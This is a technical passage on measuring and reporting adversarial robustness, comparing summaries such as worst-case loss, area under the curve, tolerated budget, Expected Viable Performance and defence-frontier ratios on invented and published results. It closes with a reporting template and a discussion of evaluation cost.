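Yang and colleagues tested agents for three simulated robots under five attacks, with budgets from 0 to 0.3 and four training seeds. They scaled the rewards so that 0 is the score for random actions and 100 the score for an expert. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the average over the five attacks is 43.6 for RORL and 40.0 for EDAC. Weighting lowers these to 37.2 and 32.2, which widens RORL's lead from 3.6 points to 5.0. Under random noise alone, EDAC leads 59.2 to 58.6 on the plain average, but RORL leads 57.4 to 57.0 on the weighted one. Both gaps are under a point, so with four seeds chance could explain the reversal.

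The hopping robot task shows an advantage of areas over $W$. SAC-10 failed to learn this task and scores only 0.8 without an attack. An attacker can't lower a score this small by much, so $W$ would make SAC-10 look robust. Its robust score is 0.95, compared with 60.7 for RORL, which puts it clearly last.

The weights depend on each budget's position in the list, not its size. If the budgets are 1, 2, 3 and 100, the last one gets 40% of the weight, the same as if it were 4. Adding more small budgets also changes the weight of the large ones. Someone who knows how much each attack strength matters should therefore set the weights directly.

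### How strong an attack the system can tolerate

Some decisions depend on the budget axis instead of the score axis. An operator who needs a score of at least 80 may want to know how strong an attack the system can withstand before it falls below that. Written with $\tau$ for the required score, the tolerated budget is

$$T_\tau = \max\{\,b : S(b') \ge \tau \ \text{for every tested } b' \le b\,\}.$$

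A tolerates a budget of 3. B and C meet the requirement only without an attack, so their tolerated budget is zero. D scores 60 without an attack, which already fails the requirement. Recording D's result as zero would wrongly rank it equal to B and C, so the evaluator should mark it as a failure.

The tolerated budget is useful to anyone who can limit the attacker. A cap at budget 3 is enough for A, but no cap in the tested range is enough for B. A report should also give the next tested budget, because A's score could fall below 80 anywhere between 3 and 4. A weak attack makes the tolerated budget look larger than it is.

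For a curve that never rises, the first budget at which the system fails and the last one at which it succeeds give the same answer. The two answers differ for C. C first fails at budget 1, so by the formula above it tolerates nothing. It last succeeds at budget 4, where it scores 83, so an evaluator who searches down from the largest budget would conclude that it tolerates the whole range. If the budgets are nested, only the first failure is a valid basis, because the attack that succeeds at budget 1 is still available at budget 4. If they are not nested, neither number describes C properly, and the evaluator should list the budgets at which it fails, in this case only budget 1.

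The tolerated budget can also change abruptly with the required score. If the requirement is 40, both A and B tolerate budget 4 and appear equally robust. At 42, A tolerates budget 3 and B only budget 1. The tolerated budget also does not reflect how badly a system fails. If the requirement is above 79, a system that scores 79 at budget 4 and one that scores 0 have the same tolerated budget, provided both meet the requirement at all smaller budgets.

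Dividing the tolerated budget by the largest plausible one gives the share of the range that a system tolerates. McCoppin and colleagues describe a tool called ROBY that does this for image classifiers. On the tested grid, A's share would be 3/4. These shares are comparable only if every system has the same largest budget, because a larger one lowers the share even if the tolerated budget stays the same.

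### The same idea for a single input

Massena and colleagues define a generalised robustness radius, which applies the same reasoning to any score on a single input. The evaluator first states what counts as a failure, such as fewer than 60% of an image's pixels receiving the right class. The radius is the smallest budget at which some permitted change causes that failure:

$$R_\kappa(X,Y) = \inf\big\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{some } \tilde X \in B(X,\varepsilon) \text{ gives } \kappa\big[h(f(\tilde X),Y)\big] = 1\big\}.$$

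Here $h$ is the score, and $\kappa$ is 1 if the score counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. For ordinary classification, failure means a wrong answer, and the radius is the smallest successful perturbation. Failure can also be defined relatively, for example as accuracy dropping below half its clean value for that image.

Computing the radius exactly is infeasible, but the method that bounds worst-case performance at a fixed budget also gives a lower bound on the radius. The invented five-pixel image from an earlier section had distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, where the 0 belongs to a pixel that is already wrong. Accuracy falls below 60% when three pixels are wrong. The squares of the three smallest distances add up to 0.05, so the attacker needs a budget of at least $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. For accuracy to fall below 40%, four pixels must be wrong, which takes a budget of at least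 $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. The true radius may be larger in both cases.

A radius for each image differs from a tolerated budget for the whole test set because average accuracy can stay above 60% while accuracy on many individual images is far lower. If every image must be usable, as when a vehicle relies on each camera frame, the distribution of radii is more informative than the tolerated budget.

### The median smallest perturbation

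The median is a common summary of such a distribution and shows how much an attacker must change a typical input. In the ten-image test set, the fifth and sixth smallest perturbations are 3/255 and 5/255, so the median is 4/255. On the robustness curve, the median is the budget at which accuracy passes 50%. If the four systems' scores are accuracies, this happens between budgets 3 and 4 for A and between 0 and 1 for the other three.

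The mean of the same distribution is the area under the curve, and it is much more sensitive to extreme values than the median. If a defence doubled the largest perturbation in the test set from 20/255 to 40/255, the mean would rise from 6.1/255 to 8.1/255 and the median would stay at 4/255. If an attack fails on some images and returns no distance for them, the mean has no definite value, but the median still exists as long as the attack breaks more than half of the images.

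That stability comes from ignoring most of the curve, so the median doesn't show how quickly the attack breaks the most fragile images or how the most robust ones fare. It is also zero for any classifier that gets more than half its inputs wrong without an attack. The RobustBench model with 44.73% clean accuracy would therefore have a median of zero, even though it keeps 32.64% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

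Some evaluators leave out the inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. This raises the median of the ten-image set from 4/255 to 5/255, but the median no longer reflects clean accuracy. A model that is right about only a few very easy images could then have an excellent median. A report should state which inputs the median covers.

### Counting only useful performance

The tolerated budget ignores how well a system does while it meets the requirement, and the area gives credit for performance too poor to be useful. Expected Viable Performance, which McCoppin and colleagues propose, combines the two. It replaces every score below the required minimum $\tau$ with zero, then averages over budgets according to how likely each one is:

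$$\text{EVP}_\tau = \sum_b p(b)\,f_\tau(b), \qquad f_\tau(b) = \begin{cases} S(b) & \text{if } S(b) \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } S(b) < \tau. \end{cases}$$

This version is for a list of budgets, while the paper's definition uses an integral over a continuous range. With a minimum of 80 and four equally likely budgets from 1 to 4, A gets (88 + 86 + 84 + 0)/4 = 64.5 and C gets 63. B and D get zero. If 70% of attacks use budget 1 and the other three budgets account for 10% each, A rises to 78.6 and C drops to 25.2. EVP suits an operator who would switch off a system that performs below the minimum and who has some idea of which attacks to expect. The probabilities are hard to justify when attackers can adapt, because once they learn that C fails at budget 1, they will all use budget 1.

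When the probabilities are unknown, McCoppin and colleagues treat all budgets as equally likely and take the area under the curve up to the first point where performance falls below the minimum. For C, with straight lines between the measurements, that point is at budget 0.2, and dividing the area by the range of 4 gives 4.25. But their practical formula sets scores below the minimum to zero and then applies the trapezoid rule to the whole list, so it includes C's recovery and gives 63.9. The two formulas agree closely only if the curve doesn't recover and the budgets are close together. B fails at every nonzero budget, yet the practical formula gives it 11.25, from the triangle between budgets 0 and 1.

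McCoppin and colleagues recommend steps of at most 0.1 for $\ell_2$ budgets. They found that the result for a CIFAR-10 classifier was stable when the steps were below 0.2. Using such small steps means EVP requires considerably more computation than testing one budget.

They used it to compare four versions of the same image classifier on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and three trained to resist attacks of different sizes. If the required accuracy is above about 95%, the ordinary version ranks as the most robust. Between 85% and 95%, the version trained against the smallest attacks does best, and as the requirement drops further, the versions trained against larger attacks take the lead in turn. This is expected, because training against large attacks lowers clean accuracy, and the measure gives no credit for accuracy below the minimum, however large the budget. The ranking therefore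 depends on the minimum, and whoever sets it can determine which version comes first.

A hard minimum also causes jumps. With equally likely budgets, raising the minimum from 84 to 85 reduces A's result from 64.5 to 43.5, because A's score of 84 at budget 3 no longer counts. McCoppin and colleagues mention softer thresholds as future work. They also offer a default minimum based on the number of classes, which is 25% accuracy for ten classes. That is better than guessing, but few operators would call a classifier with 25% accuracy viable.

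### Comparing a system with the best in a pool

None of these summaries shows whether a better result is possible. Scionis and colleagues address this with the Defense Optimality Index, which measures how far a defence's curve is from the best results of a pool of defences. The first step is to take the highest robust accuracy that any model $m$ in the pool $\mathcal M$ achieves at each budget:

$$R_*(\varepsilon) = \max_{m \in \mathcal M} R_m(\varepsilon).$$

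This upper curve is the defence frontier. It may combine several models, so there may be no single defence that matches it at every budget. The index summarises the gap between one defence's curve and the frontier over the whole range of budgets, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single reference budget.

The simplest form of the idea divides the area under a system's curve by the area under the frontier. For the four invented systems, the frontier is 90, 88, 86, 84 and 83, with most values coming from A and the last from C. The frontier's normalised area is 86.1. A's area is 94% of that, C's 86%, B's 55% and D's 29%.

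Adding a system can change all of these values. Suppose a new system scores 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88. Its curve alone becomes the frontier, with a normalised area of 90, and A's share falls to 90%, C's to 82%, B's to 52% and D's to 28%, though none of the four systems has changed. Their order stays the same because this simple ratio divides every area by the same number, so it always gives the same ranking as area. The frontier provides a scale for the areas, but only within a fixed pool, so results from different years are not comparable unless someone recalculates the older ones.

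An error in one model's evaluation also affects the others. If C's recovery is due to weak attacks, its corrected score at budget 4 is 40, the frontier there drops from 83 to 40, and A's share rises from 94% to 100%. The defence frontier is the best of several upper estimates, so it tends to include the results of whichever model the attacks tested least well.

Zhang and colleagues' overall ranking of the Dreamer agents depends more strongly on which agents are in the pool. The ranking combines four measures, with a weight of 0.55 for the area under full attack and 0.15 for each of the others. Zhang and colleagues first rescale each measure using the lowest and highest values among the four agents. A new agent that did extremely badly on one measure would therefore compress the differences between the existing agents on that measure, which could reverse their overall order.

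### Matching the summary to the decision

The table gives the value of each summary for the four systems, with C's scores as measured.

| Summary | A | B | C | D | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | Whether the largest loss is acceptable when the attacker chooses the budget |
| Normalised area | 80.75 | 47 | 73.9 | 25 | Which system to use if all attack strengths are equally likely |
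| Area divided by clean score | 90% | 52% | 82% | 42% | Which system keeps most of its normal performance on average |
| Weighted average, budgets 1 to 4 | 67.2 | 40.4 | 79.4 | 15.5 | Which system to use if strong attacks matter more |
| Tolerated budget, minimum 80 | 3 | 0 | 0 | fails at 0 | How tightly to limit the attacker |
| Budget where the score passes 50 (median) | 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | How much protection a typical input has |
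| EVP, minimum 80, equally likely budgets 1 to 4 | 64.5 | 0 | 63 | 0 | How much useful performance to expect if operators switch off a failing system |
| Area as a share of the frontier | 94% | 55% | 86% | 29% | Whether a better defence already exists in the pool |

Each of these numbers loses information, because a curve measured at five budgets has five scores that can vary separately, and many different sets of scores produce the same summary. Using two or three summaries helps less than one might expect. A system that scores 90, 90, 90, 78 and 40 has the same clean score, $W$, worst budget and area as A. But when the required score is 80, it tolerates attacks only up to budget 2. If an operator relied on those four numbers and capped attackers at budget 3, the system would fail that requirement.

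## Reporting the clean score, the seeds and the curve together

A loss of score is hard to interpret without the clean score next to it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. They repeated each task with one part of the agent's input altered, for example with a detail missing from the user's request or a false description of a tool. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost the least, falling from 40.0 to 39.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the most, falling from 88.0 to 47.0. A table of losses alone would put these two models in the wrong order for anyone who needs the work done, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored 8 points higher than Kimi-K3 on the altered tasks.

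A clean score alone is also insufficient because it doesn't show how much a model degrades. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64.0 on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, but with altered inputs, Hunyuan-3-High drops 9.9 points to 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max drops 27.6 points to 36.4.

### How much 25 tasks can show

The paper gives no intervals for these scores. If every task were scored pass or fail, 64.0 would mean 16 successes in 25, and a Wilson interval, which suits small samples, would run from 45% to 80%. APEX-Agents also awards partial credit, which makes the uncertainty somewhat smaller, but "the same clean score" still means only that the two models happened to tie on these tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual intervals, based on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that bootstrap intervals also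 perform poorly.

Each model attempted 300 altered tasks per benchmark, but these are 12 versions of the same 25 tasks, so they carry less information than 300 separate ones. To compare the two models, an evaluator can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each task. The average difference is 17.7 points. With 25 tasks, this is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the differences is below about 43 points. It could well be higher, since results on a single task can range from 0 to 100. Checking this requires the task-by-task results, because the published averages don't show how much the differences vary.

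The clean scores are the less reliable side of the comparison. Each model attempted each clean task once, and the evaluation compares that attempt with all 12 altered versions of the task, so one unlucky clean run affects 12 comparisons. Repeating the clean tasks would take only 25 more attempts per model.

The order of the two models reverses on Toolathlon, where Hunyuan-3-High loses 48.1% of its clean score and Qwen3.8-Max loses 40.8%. Qwen3.8-Max's clean score of 12.0 comes from only three successes, and a fourth clean success would have raised its relative loss to 56%. The APEX-Agents result is therefore a good reason to test the two models further, but it is weak evidence for the factor of three or for a general difference in robustness.

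These alterations are also not optimised attacks. One language model wrote them and another checked that the task could still be solved, but neither tailored them to the model under test. The published scores average over the 12 kinds of alteration, whereas an attacker would choose the most harmful kind. The scores therefore show sensitivity to faulty inputs but don't give a worst-case degradation $W$.

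### What a defence costs before any attack

A defended system's own clean score is not enough, because the defence may have lowered it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.01 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%.

Part of that gap comes from architecture, since the best ordinary model may be a larger or more modern network. Bunzel also matched 96 of the 98 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, which reduces the average gap to 7.59 points. For the 41 models with an exact match, it is 7.92 points. On ImageNet, where all 30 models have exact matches, the gap is 8.52 points to the matched networks and 17.88 to the best ordinary model. The ordinary scores come from published papers and model collections with different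 training recipes, so even an exact match doesn't fully isolate the effect of the defence.

$W$ leaves this cost out because it compares the defended model with itself. The 98 models average 53.44% under attack, about 34 points below their own clean accuracy, and they had already lost 7.59 points to the defence. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the attacker reaches a share $q$ of the inputs, and the ordinary network, with 95.08% clean accuracy, gets all of those wrong. The two networks are then equally accurate when

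$$95.08\,(1-q) = 87.49\,(1-q) + 53.44\,q,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 12%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. Against the best ordinary model, the break-even share is about 18%. The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, and an operator who fears a few very costly attacks would accept the defence at a much lower share.

Bunzel keeps the loss in clean accuracy separate from the accuracy under attack, arguing that any single number combining them hides information. A report on a defended system should also give the clean score of a comparable undefended system.

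### A complete report on invented data

Suppose evaluators compare two methods, G and H, for training image classifiers to resist attacks. They train five networks with each method, changing only the seed, and test all ten on the same 1,000 images. The budgets are 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack is AutoAttack followed by 1,000 steps of PGD from ten starting points, and an image that is misclassified at one budget counts as misclassified at all larger ones. Doubling the number of PGD steps changes no score by more than half a point. Ordinary networks with the same architecture have a clean accuracy of 95.0%.

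The raw table gives accuracy in per cent for each network, with budgets in units of 1/255:

| Method | Seed | Clean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 92 | 90 | 86 | 76 | 62 | 50 |
| G | 2 | 93 | 91 | 88 | 79 | 65 | 53 |
| G | 3 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 76 | 61 | 49 |
| G | 4 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 72 | 48 | 28 |
| G | 5 | 92 | 91 | 85 | 77 | 59 | 45 |
| H | 1 | 84 | 82 | 79 | 69 | 58 | 47 |
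| H | 2 | 85 | 83 | 81 | 71 | 60 | 50 |
| H | 3 | 83 | 81 | 77 | 68 | 57 | 46 |
| H | 4 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 67 | 55 | 43 |
| H | 5 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 49 |

The mean clean accuracy is 92.0% for G and 84.0% for H, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds. The next table gives the mean score at each budget with a 95% interval from the $t$ formula.

| Budget | G | H | G minus H |
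|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 0.9 | +8.0 |
| 1/255 | 90.0 ± 1.2 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | +8.0 |
| 2/255 | 86.0 ± 1.5 | 79.0 ± 2.0 | +7.0 |
| 4/255 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 69.0 ± 2.0 | +7.0 |
| 6/255 | 59.0 ± 8.1 | 58.0 ± 2.6 | +1.0 |
| 8/255 | 45.0 ± 12.3 | 47.0 ± 3.4 | −2.0 |

These intervals cover differences between training runs but not the choice of test images, which would add some uncertainty to each score.

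All ten networks do worst at 8/255, so $W$ is the same whether we average or minimise first. The five changes at that budget are −42, −40, −43, −63 and −47 for G, so $W$ is −47.0, with an interval from −58.5 to −35.5. For H they are −37, −35, −37, −41 and −35, so $W$ is −37.0, with an interval from −40.0 to −34.0.

H looks 10 points more robust than G by $W$, but 8 of those points come from its lower clean score and only 2 from its higher accuracy at 8/255. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from about 14 points in favour of H to 10 in favour of G.

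Suppose the operator needs at least 70% accuracy. All five G networks meet this requirement at a budget of 4/255 but not at 6/255. Two of the H networks meet it up to 4/255, and the other three only up to 2/255.

The plot has the budget on the horizontal axis, spaced to scale, and accuracy on the vertical axis from 0 to 100%. Each network gets a thin line, in one colour for G and another for H, and a thick line shows each method's mean. H's five lines stay within 7 points of each other at every budget. G's lines run close together up to 2/255, then seed 4 drops away and ends at 28%, while the other four end between 45% and 53%. A plot of the two means alone would show G and H meeting near 50% and hide this failure.

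For every image seed 4 lost, the evaluators found a perturbation that they can check, so its low score isn't a fault of the attack. The higher scores of the other four networks are uncertain, because the attack may have missed perturbations. The evaluators should attack those four with other methods before calling seed 4 an exception. The outlier also makes G's intervals at the larger budgets rough, since the $t$ formula assumes approximately normal scores.

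At 4/255, G's lead is 7.0 ± 5.0 points even with an interval wide enough to allow for comparing the methods at all six points of the curve, and its leads on clean images and at 1 and 2/255 also stay above zero. The data therefore allow this conclusion:

> Networks trained with method G were 7 to 8 points more accurate on average than those trained with method H, both without an attack and at every tested budget up to 4/255. At 8/255, the G networks averaged 45% and the H networks 47%, a difference too small to establish with five seeds. One of the five G networks fell to 28% at that budget.

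"H is more robust" isn't among the conclusions, even though H has the better $W$.

### When there is room for one row

Many papers give each system a single row in a table. For G and H, the rows would be:

| Method | Ordinary, clean | Clean (SD) | Lowest mean score (worst seed) | $W$ (95% interval) | Worst budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 95.0 | 92.0 (0.7) | 45.0 (28) | −47.0 (−58.5 to −35.5) | 8/255 |
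| H | 95.0 | 84.0 (0.7) | 47.0 (43) | −37.0 (−40.0 to −34.0) | 8/255 |

If the table is still too wide, $W$ should be the first column removed, because a reader can compute it from the clean score and the lowest score under attack. But the reader can't compute its interval from those two scores, because the interval depends on how the clean and attacked scores vary together.

The caption or the methods section then has to state the choices that could change the numbers:

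- What the score measures, and on which inputs.
- The unit of the budget, including the norm and input scale for images, with every value tested and the reason for the largest.
- The attacks and their effort, whether the evaluators kept the worst result for each input or the worst average, and how much the result changed with more effort.
- What the seeds vary (training, attack or evaluation) and how many there are.
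- Whether the evaluators averaged over seeds before taking the minimum over budgets, or the other way round.

An appendix or data file should contain the raw table and the plot, plus one line for every combination of system, seed, attack, budget and input. With that file, a reader can compute any summary in the previous section, apply a different required score, or carry successes forward to larger budgets. If the attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation, the file can list that perturbation's distance for each input instead of a separate line for each budget. The file should also include failed and unfinished runs.

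*RoAd-RL* shows how software can do most of this automatically. It runs every combination of attack, defence, budget and seed and saves the results as CSV and JSON files. It computes the seed of episode $\ell$ in a run with seed $s$ as

$$s_{\text{ep}} = (10007\,s + \ell) \bmod 2^{31}.$$

Episode 5 of the run with seed 2, for example, always has seed 20019. The formula doesn't use the attack or the budget, so the clean and attacked episodes have the same seeds and an evaluator can compare them in pairs. The paper's example command lists the environment, agent, attack, defence, budgets and seeds in a few lines, which makes it a useful record of the experiment. It doesn't give the number of attack steps, so the evaluator would have to record that separately.

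### Judging a paper that gives only two scores

If a paper reports 88% clean accuracy and 52% accuracy under attack at 8/255, a reader can calculate that the attack removes 36 points, or 41% of the clean accuracy. If the evaluation is correct, worst-case accuracy on these test images is at most 52% at 8/255 and at every larger budget. With ten equally common classes, both scores are well above chance.

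A clean accuracy of 88% and an accuracy of 52% at the largest attack budget don't put a lower limit on the network's accuracy, because a better attack might bring the 52% down. If the reader trusts the attack, accuracy at 4/255 is at least 52%, but it could be anywhere between 52% and 88%, so the reader can't tell whether most of the loss happens at small budgets or large ones. The two scores also don't show how much the defence reduced clean accuracy, or whether a second training run would give 52% again. Another paper's loss of 30 points is comparable only if it covers the same budgets and starts from a similar clean score.

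A paper's other figures can't be judged unless it states the attack budget. If it does, the next figure to ask for is the score at the same budget under a longer attack of a different kind. If the original attack is weak, more budgets and seeds would only add detail to a curve that is wrong, and the error can be as large as it was for the vision encoders in the study by Huang and colleagues.

The other results a reader needs depend on the claim. A paper that recommends a training method should report results from several training seeds. A paper about one finished model doesn't need them, and the score at half the budget would be more useful because it shows whether most of the loss occurs at small or large budgets. A company considering a defence should ask for the clean score of the same model without it.

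### How this compares with published advice

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) wrote *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* for people who test AI systems for the US Department of Defense. They recommend robustness curves and reporting performance under both average and worst-case perturbations. They would prioritize models that tolerate larger perturbations before falling below a required level of performance, meaning models with a larger tolerated budget. They encourage worst-case tests even when deliberate attacks are unlikely, because such tests may reveal other weaknesses.

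The template above follows most of this but departs from it in two ways. Brown and colleagues call a curve from optimised perturbations a lower bound on robustness, but that is true only if the attack is perfect, so the template requires reporting the attack effort and a check on it. They also prefer a model that degrades gracefully to one whose errors rise quickly, even if the first makes more errors on clean data. The break-even calculation above shows that the better choice depends on how often perturbed inputs occur.

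Some of their advice goes further than the template. They warn that developers who have seen the test data can tune a model to it, so evaluators should keep it private or use new data each time. They also recommend perturbing both the real situation and the sensor's measurements. For a speech recogniser, this means recording a person in a noisy room and also adding artificial noise to a clean recording.

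*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It concentrates on ordinary benchmarks and explicitly leaves out adversarial testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, but one of its distinctions still applies to attacks. Evaluators should judge every model's answers by the same criteria, but may prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do. Similarly, a robustness evaluation must use the same score and budgets for all systems but should adapt the attack to each one, because an identical attack is unfair if it happens to be poorly suited to one defence.

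In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on language-model benchmarks that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists problems in common reporting, including hidden assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance and inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. All three can occur with $W$, for example when a paper doesn't state whether the minimum was taken before or after averaging. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that some disclosure principles should apply to developers, governments and independent researchers, despite their different interests.

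Le and Cao urge robustness researchers to report confidence intervals and to test on large, varied data sets that include unseen data. *Evaluating the Evaluators* cautions against comparing the areas under robustness curves when models start from different clean accuracies, as G and H do.

### Do full curves cost too much?

Five budgets and five seeds require 25 attack runs per method instead of one, which may concern evaluators with limited resources. For image classifiers, though, computing the whole curve can add few queries or even reduce the total. The attack sets from Scionis and colleagues produce a curve with at most 12,000 queries per image, and the smallest set needs only 4,000, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single budget.

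At 8/255, AutoAttack needed more than 5,000 queries on seven of the eight held-out CIFAR-10 defences. The 4,000-query set of attacks gave accuracies within 0.6 points of AutoAttack's on all eight, and also produced the rest of the curve. It was weaker on one ImageNet model, giving an accuracy of 33.7% against AutoAttack's 32.2%. More queries changed the rankings very little. In six of eight combinations of norm and data set, the order of the defences by area was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. These figures exclude the computation needed to choose the attacks, for which the researchers had to run the whole pool on their reference models.

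Producing a curve with fixed-budget attacks takes more queries, but how many more depends heavily on the order of testing. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the image is misclassified, so nearly all its queries go to the images that survive. In the published results, it uses about 200 queries per image when no image survives, and nearly 100 more for each percentage point of accuracy that remains under attack. At that rate, testing a G network with average scores would take about 4,500 queries per image at 8/255 alone. Running all five budgets separately would take about 35,000, more than five times as many, because more images survive the smaller budgets.

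Starting at the largest budget avoids most of this. An image that survives the attack at 8/255 can count as a survivor at 6, 4, 2 and 1/255 without further tests, so each image goes through at most one full-length attack. The whole curve then takes fewer than 10,000 queries per image, a little over twice as many as one point. The shortcut can overestimate accuracy, as any attack can, but it can't underestimate it. It also prevents the measured curve from rising with the budget, so the evaluator can no longer use such a rise to detect a weak attack.

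For agents, the objection is stronger because every test is a long interaction. *AgentPerturb* needed 13 attempts per task, one clean and 12 altered, or 325 for each model on each benchmark. It used only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, the ones for which all 13 attempts finished within the computing budget. Altered inputs can also lengthen attempts. Hunyuan-3-High's successful attempts used 73% more tokens on average with altered inputs than on clean tasks, mostly because of a few very long attempts.

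About the same number of attempts could have covered all 79 tasks, with one clean and three altered attempts on each. That would come to 316 attempts, slightly fewer than 325, although the unfinished tasks may have been the longer ones. The wider test would reduce the standard error from the choice of tasks by about 44%, but give less information about each kind of alteration. This makes it better for comparing two models but worse for finding out which input to protect.

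The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends weighing statistical power against cost, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. In robustness tests with nested budgets, an evaluator who needs to cut costs can skip intermediate budgets without changing $W$. Reducing attack effort or the number of clean repeats is riskier because either can change $W$.
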